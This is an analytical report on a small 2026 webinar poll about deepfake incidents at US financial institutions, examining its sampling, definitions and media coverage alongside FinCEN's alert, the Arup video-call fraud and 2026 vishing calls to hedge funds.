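# The 2026 survey in which one in four US financial institutions reported deepfake incidents

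## What the survey asked and what it found

In September 2026, Wilson (2026) wrote in the trade publication Canadian HR Reporter that one in four US financial institutions had reported a deepfake incident, and that confidence in employees' ability to spot AI scams was low. Both findings in the article, *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents*, came from a report by Tandem, a US company that sells compliance software to banks and credit unions. Tandem (2026) polled only 85 people who work at financial institutions, during a webinar it ran about deepfakes, so "one in four" represents about 21 people.

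A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to pass for a real person or document. FS-ISAC (2024), a non-profit through which financial firms cooperate on cybersecurity, uses the broader term "synthetic media". Tandem's report also counts written content as deepfakes, so an email that a chatbot wrote in a manager's name could qualify.

Voice cloning uses AI to produce speech that sounds like a particular person, from a recording of them. ABA Banking Journal (2026), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, describes callers who use synthetic audio to pose as banks, payment processors or the police and get account details from customers or employees. It also describes criminals who use a fake voice to get into a customer's account.

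Attackers usually use both techniques for social engineering, which means deceiving a person, rather than breaking into a system, to get access, money or information. The most familiar form is phishing, where a fraudulent email tricks the reader into giving up a password or sending a payment. A deepfake adds a face or voice the victim already trusts.

A tabletop exercise, another term in the results, is a rehearsal in which staff talk through their response to an invented incident together. Tandem (2026) scheduled one for its customer conference that April, with a series of changing disaster scenarios. The stated purpose was to find the gaps in a plan "during the practice instead of during the live show".

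### The company that ran the poll

Tandem, LLC, one of four companies that CoNetrix, LLC owns, makes a web application for governance, risk management and compliance. Banks use it to write security policies, track suppliers, log incidents and prepare paperwork for government examiners. According to Tandem's *2025 Cybersecurity Trends Report* (2025), more than 1,700 financial institutions use the software, a suite of 11 products.

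Two of the 11 products relate directly to deepfakes. The phishing product sends employees simulated scam emails and enrols them in training. The incident management product helps institutions write a response plan and document incidents. Tandem's deepfake report ends with a section on how the company can help, which recommends both, along with its risk assessment and audit products, so Tandem sells products for addressing the weaknesses its poll describes.

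### The questions and the answers

The incident question was whether the respondent's organisation had experienced "a suspected or confirmed deepfake, voice cloning, or AI impersonation attempt". Tandem gives the answers as percentages. The right-hand column below gives the equivalent numbers of respondents, assuming all 85 answered.

| Answer | Share | People, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | 21 |
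| No | 52% | 44 |
| Don't know | 21% | 18 |
| Prefer not to say | 2% | 2 |

The converted figures add up to exactly 85, which is at least consistent with nobody having skipped the question.

A respondent could truthfully answer yes based only on a suspected attempt, even one that failed. The question set no time limit, so a strange phone call from three years ago counted the same as one from the previous week. It also combined three things, the last of which, "AI impersonation", has no obvious boundary. The 25% figure therefore doesn't show how many respondents had a cloned voice in mind and how many had a well-written email in mind.

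More than half of respondents answered no. Tandem does not discuss them in its commentary, focusing instead on the 21% who did not know and taking their uncertainty as a sign that some deepfakes are "likely going unrecognized". That may be right, but respondents who don't handle security incidents might also answer "don't know" because nobody would have told them about one.

Tandem also asked which deepfake scenario worried people most. Social engineering came first with 38% and voice cloning second with 36%. Among 85 people that is a difference of one person (32 against 31), so the order means nothing. The two options also overlap, since a phone call in a cloned voice is itself social engineering. Together they account for about three quarters of respondents. This fits reasonably well with Tandem's conclusion that its audience worries more about everyday dealings in which an attacker exploits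 a familiar voice or an existing relationship than about high-profile scenarios such as fake videos or damage to an institution's reputation.

Roughly 8% of respondents, or about seven people, had high confidence in their staff's ability to detect AI-driven threats. The majority reported "only moderate or low confidence". Tandem did not test any employees and reports no question asking employees to rate themselves, although its commentary describes both "employees and organizations" as lacking high confidence.

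In Tandem's 2025 survey of cybersecurity professionals, 61% were very or extremely confident of detecting a security incident while it was happening, and 91% agreed or strongly agreed that their training directly reduced the risk of an incident. The webinar's 8% is much lower than the 61%, but the difference doesn't show that confidence collapsed within a year, because the questions were different. The 2025 question was about security incidents of every kind, many of which institutions detect with monitoring software, while the webinar question was about whether an ordinary employee would see through an AI-made deception.

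Tandem describes the adoption of staff training on these scams as "strong", but says most of the organisations had not tested their response in realistic scenarios. It suggests that this lack of practice may partly explain their lack of confidence.

### Results without published numbers

How strong is "strong", and how many is "most"? Tandem's text does not say. The company presents six sets of results only as charts, with no figures in the accompanying text:

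- the types of institution that respondents worked for
- the size of those institutions, by assets
- the training that they give on deepfakes
- the methods that they use to verify requests
- the full range of answers on confidence in employees
- the answers on tabletop exercises

Wilson's article does not supply the missing values, and they do not seem to have appeared in writing anywhere else.

This matters a good deal for two of the six. The "most" institutions without a rehearsed response could be 51% or 95%. The confidence answers are even harder to interpret, because "moderate or low" combines two different answers. If 70% of respondents had moderate confidence in their staff and 20% had low confidence, it would be fair to report that most institutions have moderate confidence. If the two shares were swapped, "low confidence" would be accurate. Tandem's wording fits either case. When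 the company asked about incident detection in 2025, it used a five-step scale with "moderately confident" in the middle and reported each step separately.

Tandem's full 2025 survey describes its respondents in more detail than the webinar poll, for which the text gives the number of people and the occasion. The survey collected 310 responses between 2 June and 31 July 2025, all from people at institutions based in the United States. Of these, 72% worked for a bank and 23% for a credit union, and 60% came from institutions with assets of up to $1 billion. The survey report also lists respondents' roles, from cybersecurity (69%) to lending (1%). It offers no earlier deepfake figure for comparison, because its chapter on AI covers the AI tools that institutions use themselves and the AI in their suppliers' products.

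### From the webinar to the headline

The earliest dated record of the webinar's material is *Deepfakes and the Future of Security Awareness* (Weathers and Richardson, 2026), a set of slides for KEYS, Tandem's annual conference in Lubbock, Texas. Both presenters work for Tandem. The slides are dated 3 April 2026 and contain no poll results. Tandem scheduled the session for the morning of 8 April. The talk covered what deepfakes are, why people fall for them, and the visual, audio and behavioural signs that might reveal one. It ended with Tandem's incident management and phishing software.

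The webinar had the same title and almost the same description. In the webinar's listing, *Deepfakes and the Future of Security Awareness*, Tandem promises to explain "why awareness training is your best defense" and invites viewers to see how the company can help. Tandem says the 85 people answered the survey questions at this webinar.

Tandem says it polled people during a webinar, so the poll probably did not take place at the conference, which CoNetrix's *KEYS 2026* (2026) describes as an in-person event exclusively for customers. The final slide at the conference did ask the audience to fill out a survey in exchange for a sticker, but that was most likely an ordinary feedback form.

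The date of the poll is unknown. Tandem calls the webinar "recent" in its report, but neither the report nor the webinar listing is dated. The charts are labeled "2026 Deepfakes Report", so the poll probably took place in 2026, and it must have happened before Wilson's article of 16 September. It is also unclear whether the webinar came before or after the April conference.

The description of the findings changed between the survey questions and the headline, and most of the changes happened within Tandem's own report. Respondents answered a question about an "attempt", but Tandem's commentary directly below the chart of their answers refers to "a known deepfake or AI impersonation incident". An attempt that a respondent may only have suspected, such as a call from someone who sounded odd and whom a bank employee hung up on, is therefore described as a known incident.

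The same passage begins with nearly 25% of respondents and ends with "roughly 1 in 4 organizations". These are equivalent only if each of the 85 respondents came from a different institution, which Tandem does not say. Colleagues often attend the same webinar, and two from one bank would count as two organisations.

Tandem made a similar change to its wording on confidence, from "moderate or low" in the body of its report to "low confidence in detecting deepfakes" in the summary at the top.

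Wilson's article carried all of this over. Wilson writes in the first sentence that one in four institutions experienced "a suspected or confirmed deepfake incident", which keeps the qualifier, and gives the sample size in the second paragraph. The headline omits both, and the line below it mentions "low confidence in employees' ability to identify AI-generated scams". On the day of publication the headline ended with ": report", which attributed the claim to someone else. The editors had cut this by the next morning, although the page address of Wilson's first version still shows the longer headline.

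Wilson also writes that Tandem "gathered responses from 85 financial professionals" without mentioning that they were attending a webinar on deepfakes at the time. A reader would naturally assume this was an ordinary industry survey. Wilson adds that the respondents were in the United States, which Tandem's text on the poll does not specify but which is a reasonable inference from where Tandem does business.

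A few other details in the article have no apparent source in Tandem's report. Wilson writes that, according to the survey, such attempts "increasingly surface" in everyday HR and administrative work, including payment requests and help desk communications. Tandem does advise institutions to tighten their controls at points like these, but it reports no question about where the attempts arrived, and a one-time poll cannot show an increase. Wilson also attributes the term "human-layer" attacks to the report, but the term does not appear in the text on Tandem's site. Perhaps the article drew on a press release or another version of the report.

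The rest of the coverage puts the poll in a Canadian context using two outside figures. Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve Board said in April 2025 that deepfake attacks had grown twentyfold in three years, and the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre put Canadians' losses to job and employment scams in 2024 at more than $49 million. Wilson concludes that together these figures suggest AI-enabled impersonation is "no longer a hypothetical risk" for Canadian financial institutions. The second figure gives that conclusion little support, because it includes job scams that didn't use AI, and the losses fell on jobseekers, not banks.

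## What counts as a deepfake incident at a financial institution

Tandem has used two definitions of a deepfake. The slides that Weathers and Richardson showed at its April conference cover audio, video and images, while the company's report on the poll also includes written content. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects reports of suspected crimes from banks and other financial firms, also includes text. In an alert to those firms, FinCEN (2024) described deepfakes as AI-made content and listed "realistic but inauthentic videos, pictures, audio, and text".

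Including text makes a big difference because employees of a small bank will see fraudulent emails even if they never see a fake video of the chief executive.

Both definitions describe media rather than events, so anyone counting incidents must also decide whether the fake has to reach the institution itself, whether it has to deceive anyone, and how sure the institution has to be that AI was involved. The answers depend a good deal on the type of attack.

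### Forms of attack

The best-known attack is a phone call in which a familiar voice asks an employee to send money. A voice-cloning model learns from many speakers how human voices differ. It then uses a recording of one person to capture the features that make that voice recognisable, such as pitch, timbre and accent, and generates new speech with them. The attacker can type the words, or speak them and have the software convert their voice into the cloned one during the call.

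Voice cloning defeats a control that few institutions write down, people's trust in voices they know. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates who approved a $35 million transfer after hearing an executive's cloned voice. The manager had spoken to the real executive before but noticed nothing wrong. Forbes reported the case in October 2021.

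Slow controls can also fail, since a review the next morning comes too late to stop a fast attack. According to Jagtiani and colleagues, traditional wire fraud relied on long email exchanges and typically took two to three days, while deepfake attacks often finish in under 90 minutes. In some cases of executive impersonation, the money left within 10 to 30 minutes of the first contact.

In a fake video meeting, the attacker also imitates someone's face. The attacker can play a clip prepared in advance, which works as long as nobody expects a reply, or use software that swaps faces in live video, which lets the impostor answer questions. Employees who doubt an email or a call may well ask for a video meeting to check it, and a fake meeting can convince them that the email or call was genuine.

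Attackers may aim to infect a computer rather than obtain a payment directly. Google investigated an intrusion in which attackers used a hijacked Telegram account to draw the victim into a fake Zoom meeting, then tricked the victim into installing malware that collected passwords and browser data they could use to steal money. Google refers to "reported usage of AI-generated video" in the meeting, so the deepfake remained reported rather than confirmed even after a large security team investigated.

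An attacker who phones an IT help desk usually wants access to an employee's account. The caller poses as an employee who has lost a phone or forgotten a password, and asks the technician to reset the password or change the settings for multifactor authentication, the extra step (often a code or a prompt on a phone) that follows a password at login. If the technician agrees, the attacker can log in as that employee with valid credentials. *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* (Diallo, 2025), from the identity-management company Okta, described a group that had been deceiving help desk staff since August 2025 to take over accounts and alter data in payroll systems.

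A cloned voice helps with this only if the technician knows how the employee sounds, which is unlikely at a large organisation. A confident caller with the right personal details may do just as well without a cloned voice.

Call centres face the same problem when a caller poses as a customer and tries to pass the bank's identity check, which may use account questions or voice recognition. A voice recognition system stores a mathematical summary of the customer's voice and compares new calls with it. A cloned voice imitates many of the features in that summary, so a good clone may match unless the system also tests for synthetic speech.

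It is hard to say how often this works against banks. Jagtiani and colleagues, drawing on an IBM analysis, list call centres among the places where AI-generated voices are turning up, but they don't say how many cases there have been.

An attacker may be able to open an account online without talking to anyone. The bank asks for a picture of an identity document and sometimes for a live audio or video check. The attacker can alter a picture of a genuine passport or generate a new one, then combine it with stolen or invented personal details. For the live check, the attacker can use webcam software to replace the camera feed with a previously generated video. These methods target the identity verification that US rules require of banks. "Impersonation" is a slightly odd word for them because the face may not belong to a real person.

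Fake job applicants target the hiring process in a similar way. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025) describes recorded job interviews in which applicants used real-time deepfake video. Okta strongly suspected, but had not confirmed, that North Koreans had invented these applicants.

An applicant who gets the job doesn't need to break in, because the employer provides a laptop and a login. Okta also cites a January 2025 US indictment in which prosecutors accused two US residents of running a "laptop farm" in North Carolina. A laptop farm is an address where company laptops are kept so that workers in North Korea appear to be in the United States. The scheme had obtained jobs at 64 organisations, but that number covers the whole fraud and doesn't measure how often a deepfake got somebody hired.

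### FinCEN's alert of November 2024

FinCEN said in an alert on 13 November 2024 that it had seen an increase, beginning in 2023, in suspicious activity reports (SARs) describing the suspected use of deepfakes against financial institutions and their customers. US financial institutions must file a SAR when they suspect certain crimes, so a SAR does not confirm that a deepfake was used. FinCEN did not give the number of reports or the amount of money involved.

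Most of the information FinCEN drew from the reports concerns forged identity documents. Institutions had reported altered or generated images of driver's licences and passports. Criminals opened accounts with some of these forgeries and used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds, including cheque, credit card, loan and unemployment benefit fraud. Some of the accounts served as "funnel accounts", into which members of a criminal network deposit cash in one part of the country so that others can withdraw it elsewhere.

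The alert also briefly covers deepfakes in phishing and scams: fake family emergencies that use relatives' cloned voices, romance and investment scams, and criminals who pose as executives and order employees to transfer large sums. FinCEN wrote that criminals had "reportedly" impersonated executives in this way, and cited other government agencies and news stories from CNN and CNBC instead of SARs.

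The deepfakes that US institutions reported to the government in 2023 and 2024 seem to have been largely forged paperwork, at least in FinCEN's summary. Tandem's commentary on its poll emphasizes familiar voices and existing relationships, which is a rather different problem. Both may be accurate, because a compliance department that files SARs sees different attacks from an employee who answers the phone.

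Institutions often found the forgeries only when they rechecked a customer's account-opening documents. A reverse image search may match the customer's photo to an online gallery of AI-generated faces. Investigators can also examine the data stored in an image file or run detection software. Institutions found other forgeries after unusual account activity prompted them to check who had opened the account. An institution that never had a reason to recheck could have several such accounts and truthfully report no incident.

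FinCEN listed nine red flags:

- a customer's photo looks altered, or doesn't fit other details such as the date of birth
- a customer's identity documents contradict one another
- a customer uses a third-party webcam plugin during a live check, or blames technical glitches and asks to switch to another channel
- a customer refuses to use multifactor authentication
- an identity photo matches one in an online gallery of AI-generated faces
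- deepfake detection software flags a customer's photo or video
- detection software flags possible AI-written text in a customer's profile or answers
- a customer's location or device doesn't fit the identity documents
- a new or little-used account shows rapid transactions, large payments to risky recipients such as gambling sites, or many chargebacks

FinCEN warned that no single flag is conclusive. The last flag would also apply to an account that a criminal opened with a conventional forgery. All nine flags concern customers, so none would help an employee recognize a phone call that fakes the finance director's voice.

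FinCEN asked institutions to put the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in any SAR connected with the alert. This makes a count possible in principle, but it would include only cases in which an institution noticed something, suspected AI and remembered to add the term.

### Arup's loss in Hong Kong

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent a large sum to fraudsters after a video call with people who looked and sounded like senior colleagues. *AI电诈入侵华尔街，2000亿规模对冲基金遇袭！*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), reports that the employee, who worked in finance, received requests for urgent transfers that appeared to come from the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee became suspicious and asked to confirm the request by video. People who appeared to be the chief financial officer and some familiar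 colleagues then joined the call, and the employee made 15 transfers that day to five Hong Kong bank accounts. According to the article, nobody has been arrested and the money is still missing.

Jagtiani and colleagues give a shorter account, in which the video call looked routine, and do not mention any suspicion. If the employee did ask for the call, Arup lost the money even though the employee took a step that many people would consider prudent, and the fraudsters had prepared for it. That detail comes from Wallstreetcn's article, a second-hand account written well after the event, so it needs some caution.

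Sources also disagree about the amount stolen, by a factor of eight. Wallstreetcn reports US$25.6 million. Google, in an article on voice phishing that does not name the company, puts the reported theft at over HK$200 million. Jagtiani and colleagues give a figure of nearly HK$25 million, which they convert to US$3.2 million.

The first two figures agree, because HK$200 million is about US$25.6 million at roughly 7.8 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a CNN story with a headline about a finance worker paying out "$25 million". They probably mistook CNN's US dollars for Hong Kong dollars and converted them again. The right figure is almost certainly about US$25 million, and the US$3.2 million that also appears in their executive summary is too low.

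The evidence for a deepfake is unusually good in this case, even though neither of the longer accounts describes a recording or a forensic examination. An employee saw and heard several familiar people in a meeting that those people did not attend. That is hard to explain without fake video, whereas a single unfamiliar voice on a bad line has many possible explanations.

Arup is not a financial institution, though. The banks that held the sending account and the five receiving accounts saw an authorised employee making payments.

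### The 2026 calls to hedge funds

In the summer of 2026, a group of extortionists phoned employees of some of the largest investment firms in the United States. Bloomberg broke the story on 5 August. Claims Journal's reprint, *Major Hedge Funds Targeted in Wave of Attempted Cyberattacks* (2026), names the hedge funds Point72, Millennium, Two Sigma and Citadel. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Hackers hit Wall Street's biggest names with a phone-call scam*, added the private equity firms Blackstone, KKR and Apollo, the exchange operator CME, and two law firms, Paul Hastings and Greenberg Traurig.

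Google tracks the group as UNC6671, and its researchers had already described the method in May. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes a caller who rings an employee's personal mobile phone, which the company's security tools don't cover, and poses as IT staff. The caller says the employee must update multifactor authentication or switch to passkeys, which replace passwords, and directs the employee to a copy of the company's login page.

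As the employee types in a username and password, the attackers enter them on the real page. The real page requires a second step, and the employee, thinking this is part of the update, supplies the code or approves the prompt. Once logged in, the attackers register their own device so they can return.

After that, the group copies files and demands money. In one case its script downloaded more than a million files. The opening demand is typically in the millions of dollars but often falls to the low six figures once a victim negotiates. Larsen and colleagues also report threatening voicemails to executives and, in severe cases, swatting (making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's address).

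GuidePoint Security's *Bird Watching* counts 104 web addresses that the group tailored to 83 target organisations. It puts the share of financial firms at 40%, but its own breakdown by sector shows 25 out of 83, or 30%. The group approached a wide range of industries in the spring and concentrated on finance from July. GuidePoint Security also found more than $8 million in payments since April to bitcoin wallets linked to the group, averaging about $600,000 each.

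These numbers measure different things. A web address with a company's name in it shows that the group prepared to attack that company. It doesn't show that anyone there answered a call or typed in a password. GuidePoint Security still calls the 83 both "targeted organizations" and "victims". The payments show that some organisations lost money, but not which ones.

Nobody had confirmed a breach when Stanciuc wrote on 7 August, despite the word "hit" in the headline. Greenberg Traurig denied one, and Two Sigma reported no impact on its data or systems. Point72, which was still reviewing the incident, had told investors that it had been attacked but that, according to early indications, the attackers had not stolen any client information.

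### Whether the callers used AI voices

Several publications reported that the hedge fund callers used cloned voices, and most of these claims seem to come from two sentences in Bloomberg's story. In one, unnamed people familiar with the matter said the attack involved vishing, "in which cyber criminals use technology to mimic voices". Vishing is phishing by phone, and most of it needs no such technology. The sentence could be a claim about these calls or an inaccurate explanation of the term.

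The other sentence quotes Vinod Paul, whose company provides IT and security services to hedge funds. Describing what hackers in general can do, Paul said they "can also listen into a phone call and mimic the voice" of the people speaking.

Others stated the claim more firmly when they repeated it. On the same day, Cohen (2026), in *Point72, Citadel among hedge funds hit by AI vishing attacks*, cited Bloomberg's story under the line "Hackers used AI voice cloning". The OECD's AI incident monitor then logged the event as *AI Voice-Cloning Attacks Target Major Wall Street Firms* (2026), with a summary, labelled "AI generated", that adds that the attackers impersonated executives. Bloomberg had not reported that, and Google said the callers posed as IT staff. Wallstreetcn wrote that these hackers had listened in on phone calls to copy the speakers' voices, presenting Paul's general remark as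 a fact about this case.

The companies that investigated the group describe people making the calls. Larsen and colleagues write that "callers" hired by the group typically make them. Okta studied Work Panel, the group's web console, and Okta's *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* refers to "human callers" who cannot see the passwords they help to capture. Hiding the passwords from the callers would make little sense if the callers were software. GuidePoint Security, summarising Okta's findings, says the group recruits these callers through underground channels and pays them for each successful capture.

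None of this rules out AI voices, because a hired caller could speak through voice-changing software. But the caller would have little reason to clone a particular person's voice, because employees of a large fund don't usually know what the person from IT sounds like.

In *Don’t take the bait*, the law firm Ropes & Gray makes the opposite claim, that attackers used "synthetic voice replicas of senior executives" against prominent hedge funds and asset managers, along with the same kind of fake login page. It adds that several firms reported that experienced staff were fooled at first. Ropes & Gray may have learned this from clients, may be referring to other attacks in the same months, or may have relied on the press coverage.

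AI probably played a part elsewhere in the campaign. iTnews' *Okta details 'Work Panel', a turnkey SaaS platform for vishing crews* quotes Diallo's assessment that one person built the console, probably with substantial help from AI. That would make the campaign an AI-assisted crime without a deepfake. On present evidence, the use of AI voices is only suspected, and most of the calls probably didn't involve them.

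If a survey asked whether one of these funds had experienced a suspected voice-cloning attempt, an employee who had read Cohen's article would have good reason to say yes, while one who had read Google's would have good reason to say no about the same phone call.

### Attempt, suspicion, confirmation and loss

Reports of deepfake incidents tend to run together four things:

- an attempt, which is an approach that uses a deepfake, whether or not anyone falls for it
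- a suspected incident, which is an event that someone believes involved a deepfake
- a confirmed incident, where evidence has established that it did
- a loss, where money or data is gone

Whether there was an attempt depends on what the attacker did, suspicion and confirmation depend on what the institution knows, and a loss depends on the outcome. Because these categories measure different things, they don't quite form a scale on which each is rarer and more serious than the one before.

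An attempt can therefore happen without anyone suspecting it, as when a bank accepts a forged passport and never looks at it again. A suspected incident can involve no deepfake, as may have happened at the hedge funds. There can also be a loss and a crime without a deepfake, since whoever paid the $8 million may have been deceived by people using their ordinary voices. Arup's case is useful partly because it has all four, which is rare.

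Deepfakes are particularly hard to confirm. An institution needs either a recording or file it can examine, or a denial from the person who was impersonated. A denial proves that there was an impostor, but not that the impostor used AI, unless the likeness was too good for any other explanation. Phone calls to personal mobiles usually leave no recording, and few institutions will pay for forensic work on a failed scam call.

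Tandem's poll counted suspected deepfake incidents, so a bank that had lost millions to a cloned voice would give the same answer as one that had suspected an incident but lost nothing.

### Hard cases

The table applies the definitions to four events that could easily happen at a bank or credit union. The last column gives the answer that best fits the wording of Tandem's question.

| Event | Is it a deepfake? | What has happened | Answer in the poll |
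|---|---|---|---|
| A flawless email in a manager's name, possibly AI-written | Not in Tandem's slides; yes in its report and for FinCEN, if AI wrote it | Suspected incident | Yes, if the respondent suspects AI |
| An odd call that nobody recorded | Nobody can tell | Suspected incident | Yes |
| A customer pays a scammer after hearing a cloned voice, and the bank processes the payment | Yes | Attempt and loss, both outside the bank | Unclear |
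| Software rejects an AI-forged identity document | Yes | Attempt | Yes, if the respondent knows about it |

The email is the case that could change the result the most. Spelling mistakes used to be a common sign of phishing, so people may now take good English as a sign of AI. It is weak evidence, because many criminals write well and others can copy a genuine email. Larsen and colleagues drew the reverse inference about UNC6671, whose later extortion emails contained mistakes that suggested a human writer, but that evidence is also inconclusive. Someone who works from Tandem's slides would not count the email. Someone who uses the report's definition, or takes "AI impersonation" literally, could answer yes because of one well-written message.

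For the unrecorded call, the respondent has only an employee's memory to go on. The employee may remember a flat voice or a long pause before an answer, but a bad connection or a stranger reading from a script can sound like that as well as a cloned voice. The institution will never find out which it was, but "yes" is still the correct answer, even if the caller's voice was real.

A customer's payment is harder to classify because it is unclear whether the incident is the customer's or the bank's. A customer might hear a grandchild's cloned voice begging for bail money, log in with the right password on the usual phone, and send the money. The bank sees nothing wrong until the customer complains. FinCEN's alert covers schemes against customers as well as institutions, so a SAR about this payment could include the deepfake term. Tandem, however, asked about attempts that the respondent's organisation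 had experienced. A fraud investigator who had taken the complaint might well say yes, while the head of network security at the same bank might say no. Arup's bank would have had the same difficulty deciding whether the incident was its own.

The rejected document is plainly an attempt, even though the bank's controls worked and nobody lost anything, but it may never be counted. Software that turns away an applicant may record only a failed check, without a reason, and a person may never look at the picture. Even when the software flags a likely deepfake, it can be wrong, and most banks have no reason to investigate an applicant they have already refused. A bank that opens many accounts online could have hundreds of these attempts in its logs, and an employee asked about deepfake incidents at a webinar could still honestly answer "no".

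## What "one in four" says about US institutions

To get from 21 answers in a webinar to "one in four US financial institutions", a reader has to accept four premises:

1. Each of the 85 respondents stands for a different institution.
2. Those institutions resemble US financial institutions in general.
3. Respondents know what has happened where they work.
4. A "yes" means that somebody really used a deepfake.

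Tandem writes that the result "aligns with the assumption that roughly 1 in 4 organizations" had reported an incident.

The poll's 25% is accurate if it matches the share of US institutions that have faced at least one deepfake attempt, successful or not. Errors in the poll can push its figure above or below that share.

### How much is chance

Even a perfectly random draw of 85 institutions would leave the 25% uncertain, because a second draw might turn up 17 yes answers, or 26. A confidence interval is the range of true values compatible with a sample result, if the sample was random. For a sample this small, the Wilson interval is a good choice (it takes its name from the statistician Edwin B. Wilson, not from the journalist):

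$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p* is the share who said yes (21/85, or 0.247), *n* is the number of respondents (85), and *z* is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. The interval is centered on 25.8% with a half-width of 9.0 percentage points, so it runs from about 17% to 35%. Allowing only for sampling error, the true share could be anywhere from one institution in six to about one in three.

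The same formula gives a range of about 4% to 16% for the 8% with high confidence in their staff (7 of 85). One changed answer would move the 8% by more than a percentage point.

The margin-of-error formula doesn't account for who the respondents were or whether their answers were right. In its guidance on nonrandom samples, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2016) warns that the classical margin of error is too small for many if not most ordinary surveys. It adds that such margins generally assume the estimate is roughly unbiased, which readers have trouble checking.

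AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) allows pollsters to report a margin of error for a non-random sample only if they describe the model behind it in detail. Otherwise, they should state that the sample was not random, that there is no measure of precision, and how this may affect the conclusions. The code is for AAPOR's members, though the association expects all survey researchers to follow it. Tandem is right not to give a margin of error, but it omits the explanation the code calls for.

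The range of 17% to 35% is therefore a best case. It is worth calculating mainly because even the best case is so wide.

### Whether 85 people are 85 institutions

A survey can reasonably let one person answer for an organisation, and AAPOR explicitly includes people who represent organisations among survey participants. But the pollster then has to make sure that each organisation answers only once. Tandem does not report checking this. It also does not report any step to stop one person from answering twice, which AAPOR asks pollsters to disclose.

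Counting several people from the same institution could shift the result either way. If the 21 people who said yes came from only 15 institutions, and the other 64 each came from a different one, the share of institutions would be 15 of 79, or 19%. If the other 64 came in pairs from 32 institutions, and the 21 each came from a different one, it would be 21 of 53, or 40%. These are extreme cases, and we can't determine the direction of the error without a list of employers. Duplicates are slightly more likely to have raised the figure, since a bank that has just had a deepfake scare has a good reason to send several people to a webinar on the subject.

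Duplicates also make the poll less precise, because a second answer about the same institution adds little information. AAPOR asks pollsters to report how they handled such clusters, such as several people from one household. If every institution had sent two people who always agreed, the 85 answers would be about as informative as 42 or 43 independent ones, and the interval would run from about 14% to 39%.

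### Who comes to a webinar on deepfakes

The United States has roughly 8,450 insured banks and credit unions. The bank deposit insurer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, 2026), counted 4,238 banks and savings institutions in the second quarter of 2026. *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a third-quarter count of 4,205. *Quarterly Credit Union Data Summary 2026 Q1* (2026), from the credit union regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), lists 4,250 federally insured credit unions on 31 March.

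Eighty-five institutions would be 1% of that total, and "one in four" would mean about 2,100 banks and credit unions. The total may leave out some types of institution, because Wilson describes the respondents as working at banks, credit unions "and other financial institutions", which could include insurers, brokers or mortgage companies.

The precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the share of the population it covers. A random sample of 85 institutions would be about as precise for a population of 8,450 as for one of a million. The 1% share is therefore not a problem in itself, but how the 85 institutions came to be in the sample matters.

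Tandem used a convenience sample, which Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013), in *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling*, define as one chosen mainly because participants are easy to find or recruit. They don't discuss the method at length because, they say, no theory justifies drawing conclusions about a population from such a sample. They also describe three problems with non-random samples, all of which could apply here: most of the population never has a chance to take part, volunteers differ from people who don't volunteer, and many of the people invited never answer.

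Institutions that had no contact with Tandem probably never heard of the webinar. Tandem has more than 1,700 customers, about a fifth of all banks and credit unions. Customers and potential customers presumably made up much of the audience, and no one knows whether they face more or fewer deepfakes than other institutions.

A large bank has more employees to call and more customers to impersonate, so it is more likely to have had at least one attempt. US banks vary widely in size. FDIC figures for the end of 2025 list four international banks and 80 others with over $1 billion in assets and no lending specialty. Those 84 held 59% of the assets of all 4,336 insured banks, while the 945 agricultural banks held just over 1%. Most credit unions are small too. According to the NCUA, only 748 of the 4,250 have more than $500 million in assets.

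In a count of institutions, each of those agricultural banks counts as much as the largest bank in the country. "One in four institutions" is therefore mostly about small ones, and it would be a poor guide to the share of Americans whose bank had been a target. In Tandem's 2025 survey, 40% of respondents came from institutions with more than $1 billion in assets. If the webinar had a similar audience, its institutions were probably larger than average, which would raise the figure.

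The decision to attend is a more serious worry. Someone whose bank had received a strange call in the chief executive's voice would be keener than most to spend part of a working day on the subject. In the survey, 21 respondents answered yes and 64 did not. If institutions with an incident were twice as likely as others to have someone in the audience, the ratio in the population would be half that, 10.5 to 64, and the true share would be 14%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 10%.

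Self-selection could also lower the figure. Some institutions that have dealt with an attack may have trained their staff and seen no need for a webinar about red flags. If institutions with an incident were half as likely to attend as the others, the true share would be 40%. This bias seems less plausible than the opposite one, so self-selection most likely raises the figure.

People interested in deepfakes may also be better at noticing them. If so, they would answer yes more often than a random group of bank employees. This would not exaggerate the number of real attempts, because noticing more of them only reduces an undercount.

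Viewers may also have self-selected when deciding whether to answer. Tandem does not give the attendance, so the 85 respondents could be nearly everyone watching or a small minority. People with an incident to report may have been more or less willing to respond than others, and the results don't show which.

Pollsters often try to correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily. Tandem could in principle weight its results by type and size of institution. But Baker and colleagues explain that weighting removes this kind of bias only if, within each group, participation is unrelated to the answer. Among banks of the same size, those with incidents would have to be no more likely to send someone than those without, which is in doubt. In the eight or so studies Baker and colleagues review, such adjustments generally reduced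 the bias but did not eliminate it.

More respondents wouldn't have helped much either. Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that polls report a total margin of error based on the mean square error. This is the square of the bias plus the variance from chance. For Tandem's 25%, the standard error from chance is 4.7 points. If self-selection added a bias of 10 points, the typical combined error would be about 11 points. With 850 respondents recruited in the same way, it would still be about 10.

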